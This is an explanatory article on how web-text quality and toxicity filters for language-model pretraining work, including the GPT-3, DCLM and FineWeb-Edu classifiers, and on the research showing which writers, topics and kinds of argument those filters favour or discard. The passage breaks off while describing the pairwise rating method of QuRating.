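# Whose Idea of Good Reasoning Pretraining Quality and Toxicity Filters Encode

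## How web text is filtered before training, and what counts as argument

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to do this from a huge collection of writing. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained "base model" into an assistant with particular behaviour. Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers discard most web text before training starts.

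Developers filter web text automatically, since nobody could read billions of pages. Some filters are plain rules about length or punctuation. Quality filters score pages by their supposed usefulness for training and drop those below a threshold. Toxicity filters drop text that a word list or a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) marks as hateful, abusive, sexual or otherwise offensive. All of these filters affect how much argument ends up in the collection, and whose arguments those are, though no filter in common use was built to test whether an argument is sound.

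### One page through the pipeline

A columnist on a small-town newspaper's website might oppose a plan to close the public library, for example, while a few dozen readers quarrel about it in the comments.

Most open training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these snapshots are partial because the crawler works outward from a list of addresses that volunteers began in 2008. The survey also notes that an active minority of users writes most of what is online and over-represents people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The raw text is therefore skewed toward those societies before anyone filters it.

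Next, software extracts the readable text from the page's code and leaves out menus, adverts and footers. The choice of tool greatly affects how much text is kept. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors over the same 10,000 archive files in *FLUX*. One yielded 54.6 billion tokens of English and another 35.5 billion. The library column would probably survive any of them. The quarrel in the comments below it is less likely to survive, because a comment thread is hard to classify as either main text or clutter.

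A language classifier then estimates whether the text is English, and cleaning rules check for signs of junk. To find such rules, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared simple statistics of a better and a worse collection, picked candidate cut-offs, and trained small models to see which cut-offs raised benchmark scores. One rule they kept drops any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. It could remove a thread of one-line replies but would rarely remove an essay.

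Duplicate removal comes next, so if a newspaper chain ran the column on five sites, one copy stays. Then a quality classifier scores the page, and in some pipelines a toxicity classifier scores it too.

The best-documented recent example is the pipeline behind Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe starting with 252.6 billion web documents. The table shows how filtering reduced that number, based on the removal rates they report.

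| Stage | What it removes | Share of the original documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Spam and adult sites | 99% |
| Length rules | Very short and very long pages | 59% |
| Symbol rules | Pages with too few letters or too many symbols | 37% |
| Repetition rules | Pages that repeat themselves | 24% |
| Line cleaning | Stock phrases such as "read more", and pages with little else | 21% |
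| Language filter | Pages not in English | 19% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with many suspect sentences | 15% |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 5.1% |
| Near-duplicates | Copies with small changes | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | Boilerplate inside pages (14% of the text, few whole pages) | 3.8% |
| Quality score | The lowest-scoring 40% within each of 24 topics | about 2.3% |

About 96% of the documents are removed before the quality score has any effect. Ettinger and colleagues then use the score both to drop the lowest-scoring text that remains and to repeat high-scoring text in the training data, up to seven times for the top 5% of a topic.

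A table like this is a poor guide to how harsh each filter is. The Olmo 3 language filter removed only about 2.4% of the original pool, but it ran late because it is slow, and earlier rules had presumably already caught most of the foreign-language text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied an English filter by itself to a random sample of Common Crawl, and only 28.2% of the tokens survived. Two widely copied complete pipelines, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, left 13% and 2.1% of the tokens in the same sample.

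Newer pipelines have the same general shape but treat technical pages separately. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reduction of English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after the removal of near-duplicates, 14.9 trillion after rules and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. Reflection's engineers also ran the usual rules over the technical web pages in their final mixture and found that the rules would have discarded 80 to 88% of that text. They therefore separate mathematics, code and science pages early and filter each group in its own way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, let such pages skip the rules altogether. They also loosened the rules for everything else, and kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, where the traditional thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion. So developers do check what their filters discard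 when they care about that kind of text. Both pipelines filter opinion and debate with the rest of the general web.

Toxicity filtering varies more. The cleaning steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for web pages include the blocklist for adult sites but no toxicity classifier. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, describes a classifier for nine languages that is used to remove the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity. Each score covers the whole document, so abuse in the comments could get the library column removed.

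### How a filter changes the make-up of a collection

Throwing text away does not by itself change what a collection is made of. A filter that removed nine pages in ten at random would leave the same proportions of recipes, sports reports and editorials. The proportions move only when some kinds of text pass more often than others:

new share of a text type = old share × its pass rate ÷ overall pass rate

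The overall pass rate is the average over all pages, weighted by how common each type is.

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 pages, of which 100,000 (10%) are opinion pages. The first filter passes 30% of opinion pages and 50% of the others, leaving 30,000 opinion pages and 450,000 others. Its overall pass rate is 48%, so the opinion share falls to 10% × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 6.25%. The second filter passes 60% of the remaining opinion pages and 80% of the remaining others, leaving 18,000 and 360,000. This filter's overall pass rate is 78.75%, so the opinion share falls to 6.25% × 0.60 ÷ 0.7875, or about 4.8%.

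Neither hypothetical filter seems especially biased against opinion pages, but together they cut the share of those pages by about half. The odds of a page being opinion start at 1 to 9. The first filter keeps 30% of opinion pages and 50% of other pages, which multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The second keeps 60% and 80%, which multiplies them by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and brings them to 1 to 20. Each additional filter with a similar bias would lower the odds further.

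The formula's second pass rate has to be measured on pages that survived the first filter. If both filters reject the same pages, the second will look lenient, much as the Olmo 3 language filter does. Even a small share can be a large amount of text, since 5% of several trillion tokens is still far more opinion than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a pipeline repeats its high-scoring pages, the formula uses the average number of copies per page instead of the pass rate, and the tilt can grow without further deletions.

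### Argument, persuasion and manipulation

Argumentative text, such as opinion pieces, debates and disputes in comment threads, gives reasons for or against a claim. Persuasion is broader and covers any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them, with or without reasons. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons.

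The library columnist is arguing if she cites lending figures, but she is manipulating readers if she makes the figures up or uses a false deadline to frighten elderly readers into signing a petition tonight. An emotional appeal can be either. A true story about a pensioner who has nowhere else to go will move readers, and it is also a reason to keep the library open. Many real cases are harder to classify than these.

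"A good argument" is ambiguous too. In 2017 Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published a taxonomy that separates three meanings of the phrase, and researchers still build on it. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reprints its main definitions, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses the same scheme with the component parts shown here.

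| Dimension | An argument does well if | Component parts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness ("cogency") | its premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion, and are enough to support it | acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Rhetorical effectiveness | it persuades its audience, or strengthens their agreement | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language, arrangement |
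| Contribution to a discussion ("reasonableness") | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | acceptability and relevance to the debate, answers to counter-arguments |

A text can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A slick leaflet with invented lending figures may be very effective but has no cogency. An ill-tempered comment pointing out that the council counted visitors only on weekdays fails on appropriate language, but it is relevant and answers the other side. A filter that favours tidy, well-organised prose would keep the leaflet and might drop the comment. Clarity, appropriate language and arrangement are all parts of rhetorical effectiveness, so such a filter measures some of what makes text persuasive but not whether its reasoning is sound.

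Li and colleagues came closer than most to scoring logic directly. Their annotation model gives every document nine scores, including one for "logicality". Their filter then uses only four: writing, coherence, completeness and safety. They report that it rejects pages mainly for formatting defects, such as garbled text and broken sentences, and not for factual errors or poor opinions. Later, they add a separate reasoning score to scores for knowledge, educational value and helpfulness to decide which pages to keep and sample, so a page can get a high total even if its reasoning is weak.

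It is unclear whether a filter for soundness is possible, because people agree only moderately on argument quality. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts rated posts on 15 dimensions. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test whether language models could stand in for human judges, Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics and asked which argument in each pair was better on each dimension. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 with the human choices.

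That result probably understates what is feasible now. The models come from older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, that are well behind the current frontier. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement must also be noise in the human labels. The three dimensions can still be used to study which qualities a filter selects for, as long as small differences in score aren't treated as real differences between the arguments.

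### Choosing examples of good text

Sociolinguists use the term language ideology for the common, often unspoken beliefs about language that justify how a society uses it. One example is the belief that formal, edited prose is simply better than talk. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to pretraining data in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. Many quality classifiers learn from a reference collection of texts their builders consider good, often Wikipedia, books and news. Gururangan and colleagues argue that choosing this collection is a value judgement because it determines which writing the classifier will treat as worth keeping, and that any other choice would carry an ideology too. They also observe that papers on language models often use the term "high-quality" text without defining it.

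Builders do not agree on what quality means. Reflection's engineers hand-picked a set of web documents that they considered plainly good or plainly bad, including awkward cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. They then tested two widely used open classifiers on it, both of which had already been used to help build major public collections. On a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the DCLM classifier scored 0.65 and the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 0.52, barely better than chance. The set was small and deliberately difficult, and it reflects one company's idea of quality.

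Decisions about harmful text involve the same kind of judgement. Annotators for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) considered both the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it. They marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse, including an advert for cannabis sweets. In another case, an annotator objected that removal would deprive people with a medical condition of useful health information. Several safety classifiers labelled another sentence unsafe, but an annotator wrote that deleting it would mean the "loss of some political points of view."

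## Classifiers that score text by likeness to a chosen collection

Developers train this kind of quality classifier to distinguish a reference collection from other text, usually ordinary web pages. A page's score is the estimated probability that it came from the reference collection. The historical template for this method is OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and the most detailed studies of whose writing such filters favour start from copies of that filter.

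### The GPT-3 filter

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter in a short appendix. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText (web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes). The negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. Nobody checked that these pages were bad, so any good essay among them counted as a negative example.

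The classifier works in three steps:

1. Software splits a page into words, assigns each word to one of a fixed number of slots, and counts how many words land in each slot.
2. Each slot has a weight, which training has made positive if its words are more common in the good pile and negative if they are more common in the contrast pile. The classifier multiplies the counts by the weights and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a total z.
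3. It converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

This method is called logistic regression. OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the description, using open substitutes for the books and for WebText. They describe its features as n-grams (short runs of consecutive words), while Brown and colleagues mention only words. In either version, the score depends on vocabulary and hardly at all on whether the text is coherent. If the columnist who wants to save her town library replaced her real lending figures with invented ones, or put her paragraphs in a nonsensical order, her score would barely change.

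The rebuilt filter distinguished the chosen collection from the other text with 91.7% accuracy. This measures how well it recognises where text comes from, and the chosen collection comes from a fairly narrow set of sources. In the open copy of WebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the four largest sources are the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. Reddit's users, whose votes picked those pages, were 71% male in 2016, and 43% called themselves liberal while 19% called themselves conservative.

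OpenAI also gave the reference texts more weight in training, relative to their size, than the web pages it had filtered by likeness to them. It trained GPT-3 on about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 2.9 through an enlarged WebText, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

### How small differences in score grow

Brown and colleagues drew a random number for each page and kept the page if that number was larger than 1 minus its score, rather than using a fixed threshold. They wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some that looked unlike the reference texts.

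The random numbers came from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones. In the software function they used, the numbers start at zero and the chance of drawing one larger than x is (1 + x)^−9. Substituting 1 − s for x gives the chance that a page with score s survives:

chance of survival = (2 − s)^−9

| Score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
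| 0.95 | 64% |
| 0.80 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 0.45 | 1.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

Any page can survive, but the chance of survival rises steeply with its score. A page that scores 0.45 is about a quarter less likely to survive than one that scores 0.50. A page that scores 0.85 survives 28% of the time, almost eleven times as often as one that scores 0.50.

The parameter controls how strict the rule is. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an early open training collection, reports that with a similar classifier, a parameter of 1 kept 59% of documents, 3 kept 24% and 9 kept 6%. The collection's builders chose 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed, not because it marked a boundary between good and bad writing.

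Stricter filtering can make a model worse, even by developers' own measures. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40-gigabyte samples filtered at six levels of strictness. Very aggressive filtering made the models worse at downstream tasks, even though every model had the same amount of text.

### School newspapers

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter scores more highly, Gururangan and colleagues used American high-school newspapers, which provide text of one general kind by many writers, with some information about where those writers lived. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools across every state. They matched each school to census and education data by ZIP code or county, and scored every article with the rebuilt filter.

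Student journalism scored lower than professional news, but scores also varied among the students' articles. Gururangan and colleagues analysed 10,000 student opinion pieces using regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Topic mattered most. Compared with pieces about food, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale, those about sport 25 points higher, and those about music 11 points higher, while those about Christmas, clothes and holidays scored about 6 points lower. Doubling an article's length added 9 points.

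Text that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, which at the middle of the scale is the difference between 0.50 and 0.45 in the table above. Opinion writers use those words constantly when they speak from experience or address readers directly, so the penalty falls on a normal way of arguing. The topic effect matters more for anyone worried about political argument, because it can raise scores. Students' opinions about a national election scored very well, but a column about a school dress code or a local library would not have had that advantage.

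Topic, length and pronouns together explained about 34% of the variation in the opinion pieces' scores, so much of it depends on other features of the writing.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared the average scores of 968 schools. The table gives the effect of each feature with the others held fixed.

| Difference between schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
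| Share of adults with a degree 17 percentage points higher | +1 point |
| Home values twice as high | +1 point |
| Four times as many students | +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Before any such adjustment, schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher than schools in Republican-leaning ones.

Each of these effects is small, but they usually occur together. For example, one school might be in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost an eighth as much. The coefficients predict a gap of about 12 points between their articles' scores. Under the GPT-3 keep rule, an article scoring 0.50 is twice as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.38.

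That calculation shows how the rule amplifies a gap, but it doesn't measure how much rural text was lost. The features in the regression explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor predictor of its score. The rule also acts on single articles, and a school with a low average can publish some that score highly. The sample includes only schools that used one website template, and the writers are teenagers, some of whom had a teacher's help. The study is good evidence that the filter is not socially neutral, but weaker evidence of how much of the web's rural or working-class writing GPT-3 lost.

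### Reliable news, exam essays and prize-winning books

A filter with social side effects might still be useful if the text it selects is better in some other way. Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three outside judgements of quality.

They first scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considers factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considers unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from the unreliable group were presumably accurate. Even so, if the filter responded to factual reliability to any useful degree, a sample of more than 17,000 articles should have shown a difference. Unreliable outlets write in the same register as reliable ones, and register is most of what a word-counting classifier can detect.

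The second comparison comes closest to testing argument. It used 12,100 examiner-marked essays from the TOEFL, an English examination for non-native speakers, in which candidates take a position on a set question. The correlation between the filter's scores and the trained examiners' marks was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The essay question affected the filter's scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Given typical scores for each question, the keep rule would retain about 12% of the advertising essays and 0.2% of the travel essays, however well each candidate had argued. The question and the examiners' mark together explained 71% of the variation in the filter's scores, nearly all of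 it due to the question.

TOEFL examiners give marks for fluent English as well as reasoning, so their marks are an imperfect measure of how sound the reasoning is. But if the filter tracked either fluency or reasoning, its scores should have matched those marks more closely than they did.

The last comparison used Pulitzer Prize-winning books. Non-fiction and novels scored well, while poetry and plays scored below even self-published amateur fiction. The test's setup partly explains these results, because the filter's examples of good text included a large collection of books that also supplied some of the prize-winners. Still, the results show how much genre can outweigh literary merit. A verse satire or a political play is a kind of argument, and this filter would probably discard it.

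### Ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, looked beyond school newspapers and the GPT-3 filter to a wider range of writers and filters. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, used that page to identify who ran the site, and ran the filters on one other page chosen at random from the same site. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations and the rest to individuals.

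Four of the ten filters were classifiers like GPT-3's, but with different collections as their examples of good text. One scored pages by how predictable they were to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Another was a set of rules about length, repetition and common words, and the other four estimated whether a page was in English.

For each scoring filter, Lucy and colleagues examined which pages a developer would keep by taking only about the top tenth, and which they would remove by dropping only about the bottom tenth. If topic made no difference, every figure in the table would be about 10%.

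| Good examples | Share of a topic's pages in the top tenth | Share of a topic's pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books, as for GPT-3 | News 27%, film 24%, writing and books 24% | Homes 21%, property sales 18%, cleaning services 18% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | News 32%, writing and books 20%, software 20% | Property sales 20%, homes 18%, furniture and jewellery 17% |
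| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News 28%, clubs 23%, music 23% | Personal blogs 21%, furniture and jewellery 20%, homes 19% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities 26%, film 25%, music 21% | Cleaning services 22%, homes 20%, insurance 16% |

The collection chosen as the example of good text largely determines which subjects survive filtering. With the GPT-3 recipe and a strict threshold, the share of news pages would grow to 2.7 times its original level. When Wikipedia is the only example, news is no longer among the leading topics. In regressions that included topic, location, length and type of site, topic had some of the strongest effects on the quality classifiers' scores. Lucy and colleagues conclude that these filters may be selecting for subject more than for anything else.

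The choice of method also affects how topics rank. The classifier and the predictability score both used Wikipedia, but their topic rankings had a correlation of only 0.38.

A writer's occupation is partly tied to topic. The GPT-3 recipe put 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites in the top tenth of scores and 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites in the bottom tenth. The classifier based on Wikipedia put about a fifth of the pages by people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama" in the bottom tenth. Across all five of these model-based quality filters, occupations with more social prestige had slightly higher scores, and the relationship was statistically clear.

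Location had its largest effect through the English-language filters. One of them removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from northern Europe. Some of the removed East Asian pages were in English but contained many local names and places, which led the software to misidentify their language. Others mixed English with another language. Topic explains part of the gap, because many East Asian sites in the sample sold industrial equipment. After Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic, Asian pages still had the lowest scores in all four language filters. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

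Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages under every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to score higher because they have editors and marketing staff. The rule-based filter removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and contain more numbers and symbols. Even within a single topic, individuals' pages did better under nearly all the filters.

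This seems to conflict with the penalty for "I" and "you" in the school newspapers, but there personal columns were compared with other newspaper articles, while here personal websites are compared with shops and company brochures, many of which have hardly any connected prose. Individuals' sites did better as a whole, but those in the personal-blog group, whose authors write a good deal of the web's everyday opinion, were among the most heavily removed by three of the four reference-based classifiers.

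Both studies tested one filter at a time, so their percentages do not directly apply to a pipeline whose earlier rules remove many of the same pages.

### The DCLM classifier

In 2024 a widely used filter took answers to questions as its chosen collection, in place of the encyclopedia, books and news. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up DCLM, a testbed where researchers filter the same pool of web text in different ways, train identical models on the results, and compare the models on 53 benchmarks. The team also used DCLM to build its own filter.

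Li, Fang and colleagues trained their classifier to tell 200,000 examples chosen as good text from 200,000 random web pages that had already passed a set of cleaning rules. Half of the good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses for training AI assistants. The rest come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers paired each question with only its highest-voted answer, choosing the longest if there was a tie. They used only questions with at least three comments and a top answer that scored at least 5. The classifier uses fastText, a fast and simple program for sorting text, and its features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents.

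Li, Fang and colleagues chose this collection of good examples because it produced better models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the text that each version of the filter kept, then averaged each model's scores on 22 core benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Good examples | Average on core benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Assistant data and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
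| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 |

Keeping the top 20% instead of the top 10% lowered the average to 38.7. At a smaller scale, the new classifier also beat a method that asked a language model whether each page was suitable for training. Li, Fang and colleagues could not study in depth how much results vary between training runs, so small gaps may be noise, but 3.5 points is a sizeable lead.

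The core benchmarks mostly test question answering, reading comprehension and everyday common sense. One of the 53 tasks in the full set is a logical reasoning test from the American law-school entrance exam. A chosen collection made of questions and answers has an obvious advantage on these benchmarks. Li, Fang and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. In this line of work, a "high-quality" page is one that raises benchmark scores, whatever a careful reader would think of it.

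Other developers soon adopted the classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second one trained partly on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (September 2026) still included it among its data-scoring methods. The school-newspaper and AboutMe studies did not test this classifier, so their figures do not cover it.

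### Selecting good text or removing bad text

Developers usually say that these classifiers find web pages similar to the chosen collection. Researchers from Apple and the University of Oxford dispute this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*.

The argument starts from what a classifier of this sort calculates. Suppose it is as accurate as possible and has seen equal numbers of good and ordinary examples. Its score for a page is then

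s = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) is how likely such a page is in the good pile and p(web) is how likely it is on the web. Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the ratio p(good) / p(web). A page can rank highly because it is common in the good pile, or because it is rare on the web.

For example, suppose newspaper columns make up 10% of a good pile and 5% of the web, while chemistry tutorials make up 1% of the good pile and 0.1% of the web. The columns have a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67, while the tutorials have a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91. A strict threshold would therefore keep the tutorials and drop the columns, even though the developer made columns ten times as common as tutorials in the good pile.

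Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters, several chosen collections and a range of filtering thresholds. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a test of school science questions. If the filter worked by imitation, the same models should have become better at predicting text from the chosen collection. They did at first, but got worse once filtering passed a certain strictness. For two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the collection's text less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

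To see why, the researchers divided one chosen collection into ten bands by the classifier's scores. As filtering became stricter, the models kept improving on the top band and became much worse on the bottom one. The classifier was in effect filtering the chosen collection too, favouring the part that least resembled the ordinary web.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues compared training on a classifier's good examples with training on the text it selected. They first used one classifier to pick the top 20% of a web collection, which gave them a new set of good examples large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with the set as its good examples, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1% reached 53.8%. The second cut was also much stricter, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the classifier's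 effect. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that filtered text is only a substitute for a set of good examples that is too small.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that works without a chosen collection of good text. It measures how common a document's words are across the whole dataset and discards documents whose word frequencies are unusual. In a small-scale test, models trained on the remaining text averaged 9.2 on 20 benchmarks, against 7.1 with a fastText classifier and 5.8 with only the original rule-based cleaning.

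Nait Saada and colleagues also ask whether the classifier's score measures general quality. They reason that training on cleaner text should help a model even with messy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they sorted documents by classifier score. With one of the collections chosen as examples of good text, documents with average scores were better training material by this standard than either the bottom 30% or the top 5%.

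Accidental features of the good pile can also affect the score. One such pile, a set of AI-generated answers called OpenOrca, had shorter texts than the web collection, and the classifier scored shorter texts higher. The problem disappeared only when the researchers used shorter texts in the contrast pile too. The GPT-3 filter had the opposite bias, scoring school opinion pieces 9 points higher for each doubling of length. A long argument could therefore score higher or lower because of an unintended property of the reference texts.

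The Apple group recommends using these filters to remove bad pages in bulk, not to select a tiny "golden" subset. Most opinion pieces are neither spam nor tutorials, so a mild cut such as the one for Olmo 3, which drops the lowest 40% within each topic, leaves more room for them than keeping only the top 10% of everything. But the stricter cut still did better on benchmarks in the DCLM results, and Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear rule for how the best threshold changes with the amount of computing power, so developers have a practical reason to keep filtering hard.

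### When an assistant's answers define quality

When the chosen collection changes from encyclopedias and news to assistant-style answers, a different style of writing scores well. These answers address one person, assume a question with a helpful reply, and explain. A classifier that favors them may rate some writing more highly than the GPT-3 filter did. For example, a plain-spoken page that says "you" throughout looks more like a forum explanation than like Wikipedia.

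The classifier probably gives lower scores to dispute. Each Reddit example in its positive training set pairs one question with one winning answer. Replies that objected to or corrected the answer are left out by design, so the classifier gets little evidence that a dispute can be worth reading. Votes also measure what an audience liked, which is closer to rhetorical effectiveness than to soundness. And if the assistant half of the set handles contested subjects in the even, cautious tone that most assistants use, a calm overview of library funding should outscore an angry column against a library closure, even when the column has better evidence. All of this is inference from how Li, Fang and colleagues built the classifier.

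The format also does little to protect against manipulation. A page headed "Why should I sign the petition today?", followed by a friendly explanation, looks like a good answer whether or not its figures are true.

When an assistant's answers become the reference for a filter, the tone and caution that its makers gave it also influence which human writing later models learn from, including models from developers who never agreed to those choices. Li, Fang and colleagues left pages from 2023 onwards out of their pool, partly to avoid large amounts of machine-written text, but machine-written text made up half of the reference text they used to judge the remaining pages. A developer who runs the same classifier over newer web pages has no such cut-off, and pages that an assistant wrote should score well because they resemble the reference text.

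## Classifiers that learn quality from a language model's ratings

A developer can describe good text and ask a large language model to score pages against the description, instead of choosing a collection of good text. This makes the developer's idea of quality easier to inspect, because anyone can read the plain-English rating instructions and check whether they include sound argument as a criterion.

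### How FineWeb-Edu selects pages

The best-known filter of this kind produced FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb, their 15-trillion-token collection of cleaned web pages. They worked in three steps:

1. Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, read 460,000 random pages and rated each one from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. A small classifier learned to predict those ratings. One part of it, an embedding model, turns a page into a list of numbers. The other part, a linear regression, turns the numbers into a score.
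3. The classifier scored every page in FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues rounded the scores to whole numbers and dropped the pages that scored below 3.

Using a small classifier saves money. Scoring FineWeb with it took 6,000 hours on high-end GPUs, and Llama, which has more than 600 times as many parameters, would have taken far more. But the classifier's embedding model can process only 512 tokens at once, roughly 400 words. Unless a developer splits long pages into pieces, a long essay's score depends only on its opening.

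Penedo and colleagues kept 50,000 of the rated pages for testing, and the classifier had an F1 score of 82% on them. F1 falls when the classifier keeps pages that Llama rated below 3 or drops pages that Llama rated 3 or higher. The score therefore measures how well the classifier matches Llama's ratings, not whether those ratings are good.

The threshold of 3 came from benchmark results. In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. These gains are not very surprising, since text resembling school material is likely to help with school exams.

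The same change made the models worse at predicting informal writing. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets by white Americans | 99 | 192 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

Perplexity roughly doubled for the white Americans' tweets and rose 2.3-fold for those in African American English, which the models were already much worse at predicting.

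### What earns a page its points

The rating prompt tells Llama to build up the score one point at a time.

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even if there are adverts around it |
| Second | Some educational content that doesn't closely follow school standards, and may be superficial or disorganised |
| Third | Coherent text that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
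| Fourth | Something like a textbook chapter or tutorial, no harder than grade-school level, in a clear and consistent style |
| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material that follows detailed reasoning, is easy to read, and contains nothing complex or non-educational |

The third point normally decides whether a page is kept, and it depends mostly on subject and form. The column against the library closure would probably get one or two points even if its evidence were excellent, because it is about a council decision, which is not on any school curriculum. A plain summary of the history of public libraries would be much more likely to get the third point.

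The prompt mentions reasoning only in its fifth point, and a page needs only three points to pass. It does not mention accuracy, evidence, fairness or opposing views. Of the three dimensions of argument quality, it comes closest to rhetorical effectiveness, because it awards points for coherence and a clear style. A lobby group's lesson plan with invented statistics could earn four points if Llama did not detect that they were invented.

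The prompt also penalises difficult pages. Penedo and colleagues designed it this way to stop Llama from favouring highly technical text such as research abstracts. This may also lower the scores of careful arguments with many qualifications, because they are harder to read than a confident summary.

### Comparing pages in pairs

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked a model to compare pages instead of grading them one by one. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, two extracts at a time and asked one of four questions:

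- Which has the "more polished and beautiful writing style"?
- Which contains more facts and trivia, especially obscure ones?
- Which has more educational value, such as clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers?
- Which requires more expertise to understand?

Asking a model to choose between two documents seems to be more reliable than asking it to grade each one. The researchers ranked ten documents by writing style. The model's pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, compared with 0.61 for its grades out of 10.

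After collecting judgements on 250,000 pairs for each question, Wettig and colleagues converted them into ratings with this formula:

chance that the model prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating of B − rating of A))

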